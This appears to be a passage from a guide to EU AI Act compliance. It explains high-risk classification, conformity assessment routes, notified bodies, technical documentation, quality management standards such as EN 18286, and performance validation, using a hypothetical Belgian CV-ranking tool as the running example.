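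The Commission treats a program that turns a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications into a job description as exempt, because it performs a narrow procedural task. It treats a program as high-risk if it writes the description from a rough outline of the job and works out the necessary qualifications itself, because those qualifications affect who gets the job. Likewise, software that sorts degrees into standard categories may be preparatory, but software that scores how well a degree fits the vacancy is not.

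The Ghent company might argue that its tool only prepares the recruiter's decision. In the Commission's view, an output is preparatory if it gives the person deciding general information, such as the relevant rules. A specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case is more than preparatory, and ranking applicants involves evaluating each of them.

Even if the company won that argument, the tool would remain high-risk because it profiles people. Article 6(3) allows no exemption for Annex III systems that profile natural persons. Data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Estimating from a CV how well someone suits a job is profiling, though grouping people by age or height may not be.

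A system can also lose an exemption by profiling people other than the applicants. The Commission describes a system that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions. This system could fit the third exemption, but it loses it because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning before releasing the system. According to the European Commission, the document should describe the intended purpose, why the system falls under Annex III, which exemption condition it meets and why, and why it does not perform profiling. The provider must also register the system in the EU's public database. The 2026 amendment kept this duty but shortened the entry, removing, among other things, the summary of the provider's reasons. A buyer can still see which exemption the provider claims, but has to ask for the reasons.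 Market surveillance authorities can demand the full document, reclassify the system, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

### Why a human reviewer does not change the classification

A provider can't lower a system's classification just by adding a human to the process, because the system's intended purpose stays the same. Human oversight is also a requirement for high-risk systems. If adding oversight removed the high-risk status, the requirement would stop applying as soon as the provider met it.

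The human's role does matter for the exemptions in Article 6(3), because it can help to show how limited the system's own task is. It is important whether the human acts before or after the system. Suppose a recruiter reads all 120 CVs and writes a shortlist, and a program then checks that every name on it matches an application. The program could be exempt because it refines finished human work. If the program instead proposes the shortlist and the recruiter approves it, the program has influenced the decision.

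The European Commission's less obvious example is a system that runs background checks on applicants and labels them low, medium or high risk. A caseworker is formally required to review each file, but in high-volume hiring the employer may drop the "high risk" applicants before the caseworker opens their files. The Commission classes the system as high-risk because it influences who advances. A provider that relies on human review should therefore find out whether the review will happen before or after the software's output is used to exclude applicants.

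### Choosing the procedure under Article 43

Once the provider knows why its system is high-risk, Article 43 leaves it little choice.

| Why the system is high-risk | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as recruitment | Internal control (Annex VI) | None |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), with standards or common specifications fully applied | Provider chooses internal control or Annex VII | Only under Annex VII |
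| Annex III, point 1, in other cases | Assessment of the quality management system and technical documentation (Annex VII) | Notified body or, for some public users, an authority |
| Annex I, Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices | The product law's own procedure, with the AI requirements added | As the product law requires |
| Annex I, Section B, such as machinery, cars and aircraft | Sector rules instead of Article 43 | As those rules require |

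The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page of its online guide to the Act, gives the full rules for Annex III systems but still shows the old paragraph on products. Providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of the annex must use internal control. The Ghent company may pay a consultant to review its work, but it can't use the notified body procedure instead of internal control.

For products in Section A, the amended Article 43(3) adds the requirements of Section 2 to the assessment the product already undergoes. It also adds an assessment of the provider's quality management system and applies several parts of Annex VII, including those on later surveillance of that system. The manufacturer thus goes through one combined procedure. If a product also has a use listed in Annex III, as a medical device for triaging emergency patients might, the product procedure takes precedence.

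By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that identify where a product law already gives equivalent protection, so that specific duties under the AI Act can be limited. Until it does, a manufacturer planning its assessment can't know exactly which duties it will have.

### What the missing standards mean

A provider of a biometric system can choose internal control if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where these exist, for the requirements in Section 2. At present this option isn't available, because the harmonised standard that the Commission cited in October 2026 covers quality management, which falls under Article 17 in Section 3. Without standards or common specifications for risk management, data, human oversight and the other Section 2 requirements, the provider has to use Annex VII and find a notified body.

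Standards may still be available before the rules for biometrics start on 2 December 2027. Following them would be voluntary in law, but a provider that wants to assess its own biometric system would have to apply them in full, since applying only part of a standard also leads to Annex VII. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the notified body has to examine only the restricted part.

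Some product manufacturers are in a similar position. Suppose a company makes a ride-on toy car that uses AI to brake before obstacles. Toy law lets the company assess the car itself if it applies the toy standards. Because the braking system is high-risk, the company must also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover every requirement in Section 2 of the AI Act. If no such standard or specification covers human oversight in August 2028, the company has to go to a notified body even if it applies all the toy standards. Manufacturers in several industries could face this problem and need assessors in the same months.

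The amended text is also unclear about who audits the quality management system when the standards do exist. It applies the parts of Annex VII on these audits to all Section A products, but those parts describe the work of a notified body. A manufacturer that may lawfully do without a notified body therefore seems to have nobody to carry out the audits. The Commission could sensibly clarify this in its guidelines on products, due by 1 August 2027.

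### Who may carry out an outside assessment

To become a notified body, an assessor applies to the notifying authority in its country, which checks its independence and competence. Since July 2026, when the authority notifies the Commission of a body, it has had to use the codes in the new Annex XIV to specify what the body may assess. Codes starting with AIP cover products under Section A, and those starting with AIB cover the three kinds of biometric system. Codes starting with AIH cover the technology, with separate codes for systems that process text, images or sound, for generative AI, and for emerging technologies including agents.

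A notified body may therefore be competent to assess lifts but not toys, or systems that process structured data but not video. The Commission must publish a list of notified bodies and what each may assess. For a provider, the number of bodies listed matters less than whether any of them holds the right combination of codes and has time for the assessment.

Notified bodies under the existing product laws can use their interim power to assess AI only if the authorities have checked, as part of the notification under those laws, that they meet certain conditions in Article 31 on independence and competence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

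It is less clear when this interim power ends. Recital 18 describes a power lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but Article 43(3) sets only a deadline for applying, with no end date for the power. If the 18-month limit applies, the power would expire about six months before the rules for products start on 2 August 2028, and a body still waiting for its designation that August could not assess anything. Since a recital can't override an article, the better view is that a body that has applied in time may continue, but a cautious one will apply well before January 2028.

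The interim power covers only products in Section A, so it does not apply to biometrics. A body that wants to assess facial recognition needs a full designation under the AI Act, and the rules for biometric systems start eight months before those for products. To speed up designation, Parliament and the Council introduced a single application for bodies that want designation under both the AI Act and a product law, provided that the product law has such a procedure.

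Under the new Article 75(1e), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, is responsible for outside assessments of the systems it supervises exclusively. These are systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that developed the model, with several exceptions, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The first category excludes regulated products, so the rule will matter there mainly for biometrics. It could apply, for example, to a model developer that sells software for recognising callers' emotions from their voices.

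The European Parliament and Council require the Commission to entrust the testing to notified bodies acting on its behalf, so the AI Office will not do it itself. The provider still pays the notified body directly. Under the ordinary Annex VII procedure the provider may choose any notified body, but here the Commission assigns the work and can withdraw it from a body that performs badly. This removes one incentive for an assessor to be lenient, the hope that the provider will choose it again.

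### Three systems taken through the decision

The ranking tool is not a regulated product, so Article 6(1) does not apply. Its use is listed in point 4(a) of Annex III, and it has no exemption because it evaluates and profiles applicants. The company therefore follows internal control and has to complete it before releasing a new tool after 2 December 2027. Using a language model to extract text from CVs does not alone bring the tool under the AI Office, because the model comes from an outside supplier.

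The stadium software compares the faces of people in the stands with photographs of banned fans. According to the European Commission, a remote biometric identification system identifies people, does so without their active involvement, and compares their biometric data with a reference database. The stadium software does all three. The Commission does not count a gate where staff present their faces to a camera to enter a power plant as remote identification, even if the system compares each face with a whole list of authorised people. It also excludes a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport, unless the gate also checks the face against a criminal database.

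Before choosing a procedure, the provider has to check whether the use is legal. Article 5 bans real-time remote identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions. The ban does not cover a football club acting on its own behalf, but data-protection law may still forbid the club's system, and high-risk status does not make it lawful. If the use is lawful, the provider currently follows Annex VII and uses a notified body with the code AIB 0201, because standards are lacking.

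If the provider develops a version for the police to search recordings after a match, a different body assesses it. The market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for systems intended for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions. It therefore both approves the system before release and supervises it afterwards. This keeps sensitive police systems away from private assessors, but an authority that later finds a fault may have to admit that it missed it before release.

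The **X-ray software** is a medical device in its own right, so the narrower definition of a safety component does not affect it. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis is in class IIa or higher, and devices in these classes normally need assessment by a notified body. The software therefore meets both conditions of Article 6(1). The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of national device authorities, and the AI Board, its counterpart for the AI Act, took the same approach in their joint guidance of June 2025 (MDCG 2025-6). The guidance also states that high-risk status under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher class under device law.

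The manufacturer follows the device procedure, and the notified body examines the AI requirements as part of it. From August 2028, the manufacturer will need a notified body that is competent for both the device and the AI requirements, with the codes for medical devices and for systems that process images.

This could change, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would move medical devices to Section B of Annex I, as has since happened to machinery. The 2026 amendment left them in Section A, so for now the combined procedure is the one to prepare for. If the legislature adopts the move, the AI requirements will apply to manufacturers through device law instead. A reform that placed some diagnostic software in a class that does not require assessment by a notified body would have a larger effect, because that software would no longer be high-risk under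 Article 6(1).

A gap of this kind already exists for custom-made devices, which are made for a single patient. Jacobs and colleagues point out that, except for implants in the highest class, these devices don't need assessment by a notified body, even in classes where mass-produced devices do. AI in the exempt devices therefore falls outside Article 6(1), and its makers also avoid the AI Act's requirements. Jacobs and colleagues call for an urgent correction, but the 2026 amendment did not make one.

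### The debate over self-assessment

Jacobs and colleagues argue more broadly that procedures designed for physical products are poorly suited to AI and to the risks it poses to fundamental rights. All four work for the German Accreditation Body, which accredits conformity assessment bodies, but they write in their own names. They point out that some AI systems change after release and others behave in ways nobody can fully predict, so a single inspection of the product is inconclusive. An assessor also has to examine how the company deals with changes and unexpected results, and has to come back later to see whether it follows its own procedures, which can only be seen over time.

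The ranking tool might slightly favour applicants without career breaks. Recruiters would then interview and hire more of these applicants, and the company would use the hires to train the next version, which would favour such applicants more strongly. An inspection at release might find only a small difference. Jacobs and colleagues warn that procedures suited to finding faults in physical production may miss this kind of growing bias.

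A paper comparing the procedures in the product laws found that many did not require an audit of the company's quality management system. Annex VII of the AI Act requires both this audit and continued surveillance. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment would have added the audit for products but dropped the rules on examining the technical documentation and testing the system. The paper objected that an assessor could then approve the organisation without looking at the AI.

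Parliament and Council kept both parts. The adopted Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system, an examination of the AI system and later surveillance. These requirements address much of the procedural criticism for products that go to a notified body. Jacobs and colleagues could not take the amendment into account because their article was published a week before it appeared in the Official Journal.

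The criticism now applies mainly to Annex III. Internal control under Annex VI involves neither an outside assessor nor the continued surveillance that Annex VII requires. The Ghent company has to monitor its tool after release, but no assessor checks that it does. A lift with AI in its safety system will therefore often get closer outside scrutiny than software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university.

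In recital 125 of the original Act, the legislature explained that it limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers are experienced in product safety, and stand-alone AI systems pose different risks. Requiring notified bodies for every Annex III system would also have created more demand than the few qualified assessors could meet, and small providers would have waited longest.

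An outside assessor does not guarantee independence either. Jacobs and colleagues report that other scholars criticise the reliance on private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. Without standards, a notified body would also have no better definition of fair hiring than the Ghent company has.

An outsider can spot many failures without an agreed measure of fairness, such as that nobody tested a hiring tool on CVs in French, or that the company advertises something the technical file excludes. The company's own staff could notice these things too, but they are under pressure to launch on time. The case for at least occasional outside checks seems strong for systems that can shut people out of work or credit, even if a full assessment of every system is impractical for now.

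Under Article 43(6), the Commission can adopt delegated acts extending all or part of the Annex VII procedure to points 2 to 8 of Annex III. It must consider how well internal control prevents or reduces risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It could start with one use, such as recruitment, or with one part of the procedure, such as the audit of the quality management system. Parliament or the Council can block the act within three months, or six if either extends the period.

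The Commission's power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must report on the power nine months before the period ends, around the start of November 2028, when the rules for Annex III will have applied for eleven months. Providers keep the files from internal control, so evidence of how well internal control works will have to come largely from market surveillance authorities that request those files.

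## Preparing the technical documentation and the quality management system

Under internal control, the Ghent company will assess its tool mostly by comparing two sets of documents with the law. The first is a technical file on version 3.2 of the tool, and the second is the written procedures the company follows to build and maintain its software. As the provider, the company must update the technical file whenever necessary (Article 11) and keep it for ten years after release (Article 18). If it releases the tool in January 2028, an inspector in 2037 may have to work out from the file why the company thought the tool treated applicants fairly, long after the engineers have left.

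### Annex IV, point by point

Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the file under nine points.

| Point of Annex IV | What the provider puts there | What an assessor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, version, connections to other software, the recruiter's screen, instructions for use | The same purpose here as in the instructions, and the version number of the software on sale |
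| 2. Elements and development | Design choices, architecture, data, oversight assessment, tests, security | Reasons for the choices, and dated test reports with a signature |
| 3. Functioning and control | Capabilities and limits, accuracy overall and for specific groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, oversight measures | Separate figures for applicants with foreign diplomas or career breaks |
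| 4. Performance metrics | Why the metrics suit this system | A reason connected with invitations to interview |
| 5. Risk management | The process under Article 9 | A measure and a test for each risk |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the system's life | A change log that agrees with the releases |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | An explanation for every requirement without a standard |
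| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | The system named in point 1 |
| 9. After release | How the provider will evaluate performance in use, with a monitoring plan | Who looks at which figures, and how often |

The purpose therefore belongs in point 1 and the limits in point 3. The deployer also needs the limits in the instructions for use. Test reports go under point 2, and the accuracy figures drawn from them appear again under point 3. Under point 2, the company assesses which human oversight measures recruiters need, and under point 3 it describes those measures, so an assessor can compare the two passages.

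Point 2 is the longest and usually the most revealing. The provider has to state what it designed the system to optimise for, what it assumed about the people concerned, and which trade-offs it made to meet the requirements. The provider of the ranking tool may in fact have optimised it for agreement with recruiters' past decisions. An assessor who reads this in the documentation will know to check for the recruiters' prejudices, which the tool will have learned along with their judgement.

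The company also has to explain how it used other firms' components, such as the language model that extracts text from CVs. Article 25(4), as amended by the EU in 2026, requires the provider and the supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A firm of forty people will probably have to accept a large supplier's standard terms, so it should read them before building on the model.

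Some parts of the file could become easier to write. If the tool falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and meets the conditions in that law, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The Commission has to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan in point 9 by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III start. Point 7 is long at present because no cited standard covers any of the requirements in Section 2, so the company has to describe its own solution to each.

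### The simplified form for smaller firms

With forty employees, the Ghent company is a small enterprise unless it belongs to a larger group. Small and medium-sized enterprises may provide the elements of Annex IV in a simplified manner, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to small mid-caps, the next size up. A firm that chooses this option must use the Commission's form, which notified bodies must accept.

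The Act has provided for a form since 2024 without setting a deadline, and the amended Article 11 still states only that the Commission "shall establish" one. A company should therefore check that the Commission has published the form before planning to use it. Without the form, the company can't use the simplified route by creating its own shorter format.

The form can shorten the writing, but the file must still contain evidence that the system meets the requirements. A small firm therefore has to run the same tests as a large one, and these will probably cost more than the paperwork.

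### Risk management under Article 9

Most of the evidence in the technical documentation comes from the risk management process. Article 9 describes this process as continuous and iterative, running throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It estimates and evaluates these risks, along with those from reasonably foreseeable misuse and, after release, any found in monitoring data. It then adopts measures to address the risks, tests those measures and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

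The process covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The Ghent company therefore has to address a score that misjudges French diplomas, but not the possibility that recruiters lose their jobs to software. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Minors are relevant here because teenagers apply for student jobs in offices.

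Article 9 also sets an order of preference among measures. The provider first removes or reduces the risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for risks it can't remove, such as a screen that prevents a recruiter from rejecting an unopened CV. It also gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual is the cheapest measure and often the weakest, so an assessor should ask why the provider could not change the software instead.

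The provider has to judge the remaining risk acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The second judgement is easy to skip, but assessing each risk separately misses their combined effect. Suppose the tool slightly undervalues foreign diplomas, career breaks and CVs in an unusual layout, and the company accepts each effect because it is small. All three may disadvantage the same applicant, such as a woman who trained in Morocco, spent two years at home with a child and wrote her CV from a foreign template.

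"Acceptable" has no definition in the Act. The provider decides what it means, in writing, and an authority can disagree later.

### One risk followed through the file

A traceability table links each risk to the measure against it, the test of that measure and the location of the evidence in the file. Suppose the company's engineers notice that version 3.1 ranks suitable applicants low if they have had career breaks. The scoring model learned from recruiters who preferred unbroken careers, so it treats the time since someone's last job as a sign that they are unsuitable. Since women take more parental leave than men, this may also amount to indirect sex discrimination.

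For version 3.2 the engineers remove the dates and lengths of gaps from the scoring model's inputs and retrain it. They can't assume this solves the problem, because the model may still infer a gap from other details, such as old software skills.

They test the change on 400 CVs with no career break, from applicants whom recruiters had judged suitable. They copy each CV and add an 18-month break, keeping the qualifications and total experience the same. They then rank the original and the copy separately against the same competitors, and count how often each reaches the top ten. They chose the top ten because some recruiters will read no further regardless of the instructions, which is a foreseeable misuse.

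Before running the test, the company decides that a break may reduce the share of suitable applicants in the top ten by no more than 5 percentage points. To allow for chance, it applies the limit to the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

In version 3.1, 312 originals but only 252 copies reach the top ten, a loss of 15 points. In version 3.2 the numbers are 308 and 300. Eighteen copies drop out of the top ten and another ten move in, so the net loss is 8 in 400, or 2 points. The confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 4.6, and the tool narrowly passes.

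| Traceability entry | Career breaks, version 3.2 | Place in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The tool ranks suitable applicants with career breaks too low, and they miss an interview | Points 3 and 5 |
| Measure | Gap dates and lengths removed from the scoring inputs; recruiters must open a CV before rejecting it | Points 2 and 3 |
| Test | 400 pairs of CVs, with and without an 18-month break | Point 2, signed report |
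| Acceptance criterion | Loss of top-ten places below 5 points at the upper end of the 95% interval | Point 5, with the reason for the metric in point 4 |
| Result | Loss of 2 points, upper end 4.6 | Point 2, repeated in point 3 |
| Remaining risk | A few suitable applicants may still lose a top-ten place because of a break | Point 5, and in the instructions for use |

An assessor can start from any cell and trace it to the others. For example, if the instructions don't mention any remaining disadvantage for people with career breaks, the last row is false.

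With the paired design, the company did not need recruiters to say which real applicants with breaks were suitable. Those recruiters may share the prejudice that caused the problem. But the 400 copies differ from the CVs of people who return to work, who often have older certificates or a spell of part-time jobs. The company should also look at real CVs with breaks, even if it has only a few dozen.

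The 5-point limit is also open to challenge. Neither the Act nor a cited standard sets a limit, so the company chose its own, and it has to justify that choice with a reason other than that version 3.2 passed. Choosing a sensible accuracy measure is a larger question that belongs to performance validation.

Some tests need data that companies normally may not use. To test whether the tool disadvantages people whose break was due to illness, the company would need health data, one of the special categories that data-protection law restricts. Article 4a, inserted by the 2026 amendment, allows a provider to process such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The provider must limit access to the data, must not pass them to anyone else, and must record why it needed them. It must also delete them once it has corrected the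 bias, or earlier if their retention period ends. An inspector in 2037 will therefore be unable to repeat the test, so the report must describe the method and results in enough detail for the inspector to assess the test without the data.

### The quality management system under Article 17

The quality management system covers the whole company. Article 17 lists thirteen elements, including a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for design and testing, data management, the risk management process of Article 9, incident reporting, record-keeping and an accountability framework defining who is responsible for what.

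An audit of the quality management system checks whether the company's procedures work. Suppose a company rule requires engineers to fix acceptance criteria before they test. An auditor picks three recent releases, looks up when the engineers wrote down the criteria and ran the tests, and asks a newly hired engineer to explain the rule. If the criteria came first and the new engineer knows the rule, the procedure works. Whether 5 points was a reasonable limit and whether version 3.2 ranks people fairly are questions for an assessment of the tool.

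A company can follow good procedures and still release a bad tool, for example by choosing a poor metric. It can also build a good tool without any procedures, but nobody could then rely on the next version. An assessment of the tool covers one version on one date, whereas an audit of the procedures gives some reason to trust later versions. The audit also gives some assurance that the technical documentation describes the software customers received, which can't be established by reading the documentation alone.

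The amended Article 17(2) requires the quality management system to be proportionate to the provider's size, without lowering the level of protection. For the Ghent company, a shared folder and a monthly meeting might be enough. The 2026 amendment also lets all small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises simplify some elements of the system, which only microenterprises could do before. If a software group bought 30% of the Ghent company, it would normally become a partner enterprise, and the company would lose this option even if it remained small. The Commission still has to develop guidelines on which elements a firm may simplify.

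### EN 18286 and the reach of its presumption

Providers can use EN 18286:2026 as a ready-made structure for their quality management system. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the two European standards bodies adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and announced its publication at the end of that month. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

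The contents list of the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 gives a fair idea of what the standard covers, though the clause numbers have since changed. The draft begins with regulatory strategy, management responsibilities and staff competence. It then covers design, testing, data management, supply chains, changes, monitoring after release and incident reports. An annex describes how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights. For the ranking tool, this could mean asking an organisation for people returning to work what usually goes wrong with their applications.

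Companies that already have a quality system don't need a second one. For instance, the draft allows a medical device maker to add the new requirements to the system it runs under ISO 13485, the quality standard for that industry.

The standard's presumption of conformity concerns Article 17, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* names as the article the standard helps providers comply with. To find out exactly which parts of Article 17 it covers, a provider has to read both Annex ZA of the standard, which matches its clauses with provisions of the Act, and the Implementing Decision, which would contain any restriction on the citation.

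The better view is that a standard on Article 17 creates a presumption of conformity, although on a literal reading of Article 40(1) it might not. Article 40(1), the source of the presumption for high-risk systems, refers to the requirements in Section 2, and Article 17 is in Section 3. In its revised request to the standards bodies, the European Commission also described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. However, the Commission regards Article 17 as an essential requirement, and in 2026 the legislature added a subparagraph to Article 40(2) that refers to a presumption of conformity with "requirements or obligations" in both sections. The legislature did not amend Article 40(1), which would have removed the doubt.

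Following EN 18286 doesn't show that a system meets Articles 9 to 15. Although the draft's introduction describes quality as compliance with all the requirements of the Act that apply to providers, a quality management standard only requires a company to have a method for meeting them. It doesn't specify what counts as meeting them. An auditor can confirm that the Ghent company plans its tests, runs them and keeps the reports, but that procedure doesn't determine how many places an applicant with a career break may lose. The other harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail, but they are not finished. The draft has an annex on how EN 18286 works with them.

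The standard that CEN-CENELEC announced with the sentence "This standard changes everything" may change a good deal for a company with no procedures. Little changes for applicants until the company also has a sound way of testing how it ranks them.

Some companies are already certified to ISO/IEC 42001:2023, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation. The Commission has not cited this standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 manages AI largely according to its own objectives, whereas EN 18286 is based on a provider's duties under the Act. The two standards still overlap, and the draft of EN 18286 includes a table of corresponding clauses, so a certified company can reuse much of its work.

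### The other standards

The standards bodies missed both their first deadline and the extension to August 2025 that the Commission then gave them, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026) by Tristan Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service. When Marcelin updated the text on 21 October 2026, all the requested standards except EN 18286 were still in development. Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's website on quality and standards, lists the numbers of the main drafts.

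| Draft | Subject | Main article it would serve |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Article 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Article 12 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Article 13 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Article 14 |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision systems | Article 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15 |

The drafts on risk management and bias would help the Ghent company most. It can already use them for methods, though they create no presumption of conformity and may still change. The draft on computer vision won't help, because the company's tool processes text.

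Publication alone does not give a standard a presumption of conformity. Portail Qualité lists a finished standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which the Commission has not cited for the Act. A planned technical report, CEN/CLC/TR 18347, will explain how the standards fit together. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, it will contain no requirements and create no such presumption.

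To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if the preceding consultation of their national members, the Enquiry, ends positively. They then deal with the comments in the next version, which the drafting committee starts to prepare immediately after publication, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They call this an exceptional and temporary measure. It is a reasonable trade-off for having standards before December 2027, but a provider may have to follow a first edition with faults that national experts have already pointed out, and then adapt to a second.

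Product makers will wait even longer for standards. The 2026 amendment directs the Commission to request standards that serve both the AI Act and a product law. Under Recital 21, these should build on the harmonised standards already cited under the AI Act, of which there is only one so far.

### Typical defects in the file

Many files are poor because the company built the software first and hired a consultant months later to document it. The consultant can describe what the tool does but has to guess why the engineers built it that way, so the reasons under point 2 read like excuses. An assessor can often tell, because every document has the same date, the acceptance criteria lie just above the results, and the file shows no failed tests. In an honest file for version 3.2, the loss of 15 points in version 3.1 would be one of the most persuasive entries, because it shows that the test can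 detect the problem.

Another common defect is a generic risk list. An entry such as "Bias: medium. Measure: regular monitoring" could apply equally to a credit-scoring system or a stadium camera. A quick check is to replace the product's name with that of an unrelated product and see whether any sentence becomes false. The standards bodies are preparing a checklist of AI risks, which may help a company notice risks it has forgotten, but copying it into the file unchanged would produce another generic list.

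The hardest defect to notice is that documents in the file describe different versions of the system. Each document may be accurate on its own, but, for example, the test report covers version 3.1, the screenshots in the instructions come from 3.0, and the supplier has replaced the language model since the engineers tested the extraction of diplomas. To prevent this, the company can print the build numbers of the software and the supplier's model on every report, and block the release until those numbers match the versions being released. That rule belongs in the quality management system, where an auditor can check whether anyone has overridden it.

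## How conformity assessment differs from performance validation

Performance validation measures how well a system does its task on data, or in settings, that represent its use. Conformity assessment establishes whether a defined system, for a stated purpose, meets all the legal requirements. Suppose the Ghent company runs version 3.2 of its ranking tool on 1,000 old applications, and the tool picks out 90% of the suitable applicants. The result belongs in the technical file, but it doesn't establish that the company may sell the tool. Validation is a necessary part of the assessment, but many of the requirements concern other things, such as logs, instructions and human oversight.

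| | Performance validation | Conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How well does the tool find suitable applicants? | Does the tool, for its intended purpose, meet every requirement in Articles 9 to 15? |
| Object | A model or system on a particular set of data | One version of the whole system, with its documentation and the provider's quality management system |
| Criterion | A metric, often with a threshold | The law, or a harmonised standard if one exists |
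| Evidence | Test results | Test results, risk analysis, records about the data, logs, instructions, oversight design |
| Assessor | Anyone with access and suitable data, such as a university or a customer | The provider, or a notified body where Article 43 calls for one |
| Consequence | A figure that people can use as they like | The provider may declare conformity and release the system, or has to fix it first |

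Researchers can validate a model that nobody sells, often only to find out whether it beats another model. An assessor needs a product with a version number and an intended purpose. A new version may be better than the previous one and every competitor's tool and still fail to meet a requirement.

Under Article 3 of the Act, engineers use "validation data" to tune a system during development and "testing data" to independently confirm its performance before release. The Ghent company therefore validates its tool's performance on testing data, not validation data. If the same CVs were used for both tuning and testing, an assessor should distrust the result, because the engineers would have adjusted the tool until it did well on those CVs.

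*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) maps the Act to methods of checking a system, only some of which involve measurement. It divides them into tests, which measure the system's behaviour, and controls, which examine processes, documents and safeguards. Five of the seven methods for robustness and safety are tests, such as feeding the system extreme cases, while all seven for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time.

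For accuracy itself, Buscemi and colleagues list only a calibration check, which tests whether the system's confidence scores match its results. Calibration is useful but far from sufficient. If 10% of applicants are suitable, a tool that gives every applicant a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish suitable applicants from unsuitable ones.

### What the Act requires of performance

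Article 3(18) defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a test score has little legal meaning until somebody relates it to that purpose. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that "accuracy" here is broader than statistical accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct. In its request for standards, the Commission used the word to mean a system's capability to do the task it was designed for.

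Article 15 sets several requirements that an ordinary accuracy figure doesn't measure. Systems have to withstand errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. If a system continues to learn after release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. Systems also have to resist outsiders who try to alter their output. For example, an applicant might copy the job requirements into a CV in white text on a white page, so that the software reads text the recruiter can't see. The Ghent company could measure accuracy on thousands of CVs without hidden text and still not know whether this trick works.

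Article 9 requires a provider to fix its metrics and thresholds before testing, partly for a statistical reason. Suppose an inadequate tool has a 5% chance of looking adequate by luck on any one measure. If the provider tries twenty independent measures and reports the best, the chance that at least one looks adequate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Fixing the measure in advance removes this advantage, though it doesn't stop a provider from choosing an undemanding threshold.

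Articles 13 and 15 also require the provider to state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy that deployers can expect, the metrics used to measure it and any known circumstances that could change it. A supermarket chain that reads "90% of suitable applicants, on office vacancies in Belgium" can check the figure against its own vacancies and complain if the result is only 70%.

A provider's duty to document how a system performs for specific groups of people is stronger than its duty to tell deployers. Annex IV requires the technical file to give the system's accuracy for the groups it will be used on. According to the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the instructions need to include performance for those groups only "when appropriate". A provider could try to keep an embarrassing figure in the file, where customers won't see it. For a recruitment tool, it is hard to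 think of a good reason to omit the figure from the instructions, since the employer also has duties under discrimination law.

### Data that fit the purpose

The reliability of a performance figure depends on the data behind it, and Article 10 sets the rules for those data. They must be representative for the intended purpose and as complete and free of errors as the provider can make them. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on which the system will be used. The provider can meet these conditions by combining data sets, such as one of Dutch CVs and one of French CVs. If a system involves no training, the rules apply only to its testing data.

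The provider must also know where its data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. It must control preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning, look for biases, and identify data gaps that prevent compliance. A draft European standard on the quality and governance of datasets, prEN 18284, should eventually supply detail, but in July Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed it as under development.

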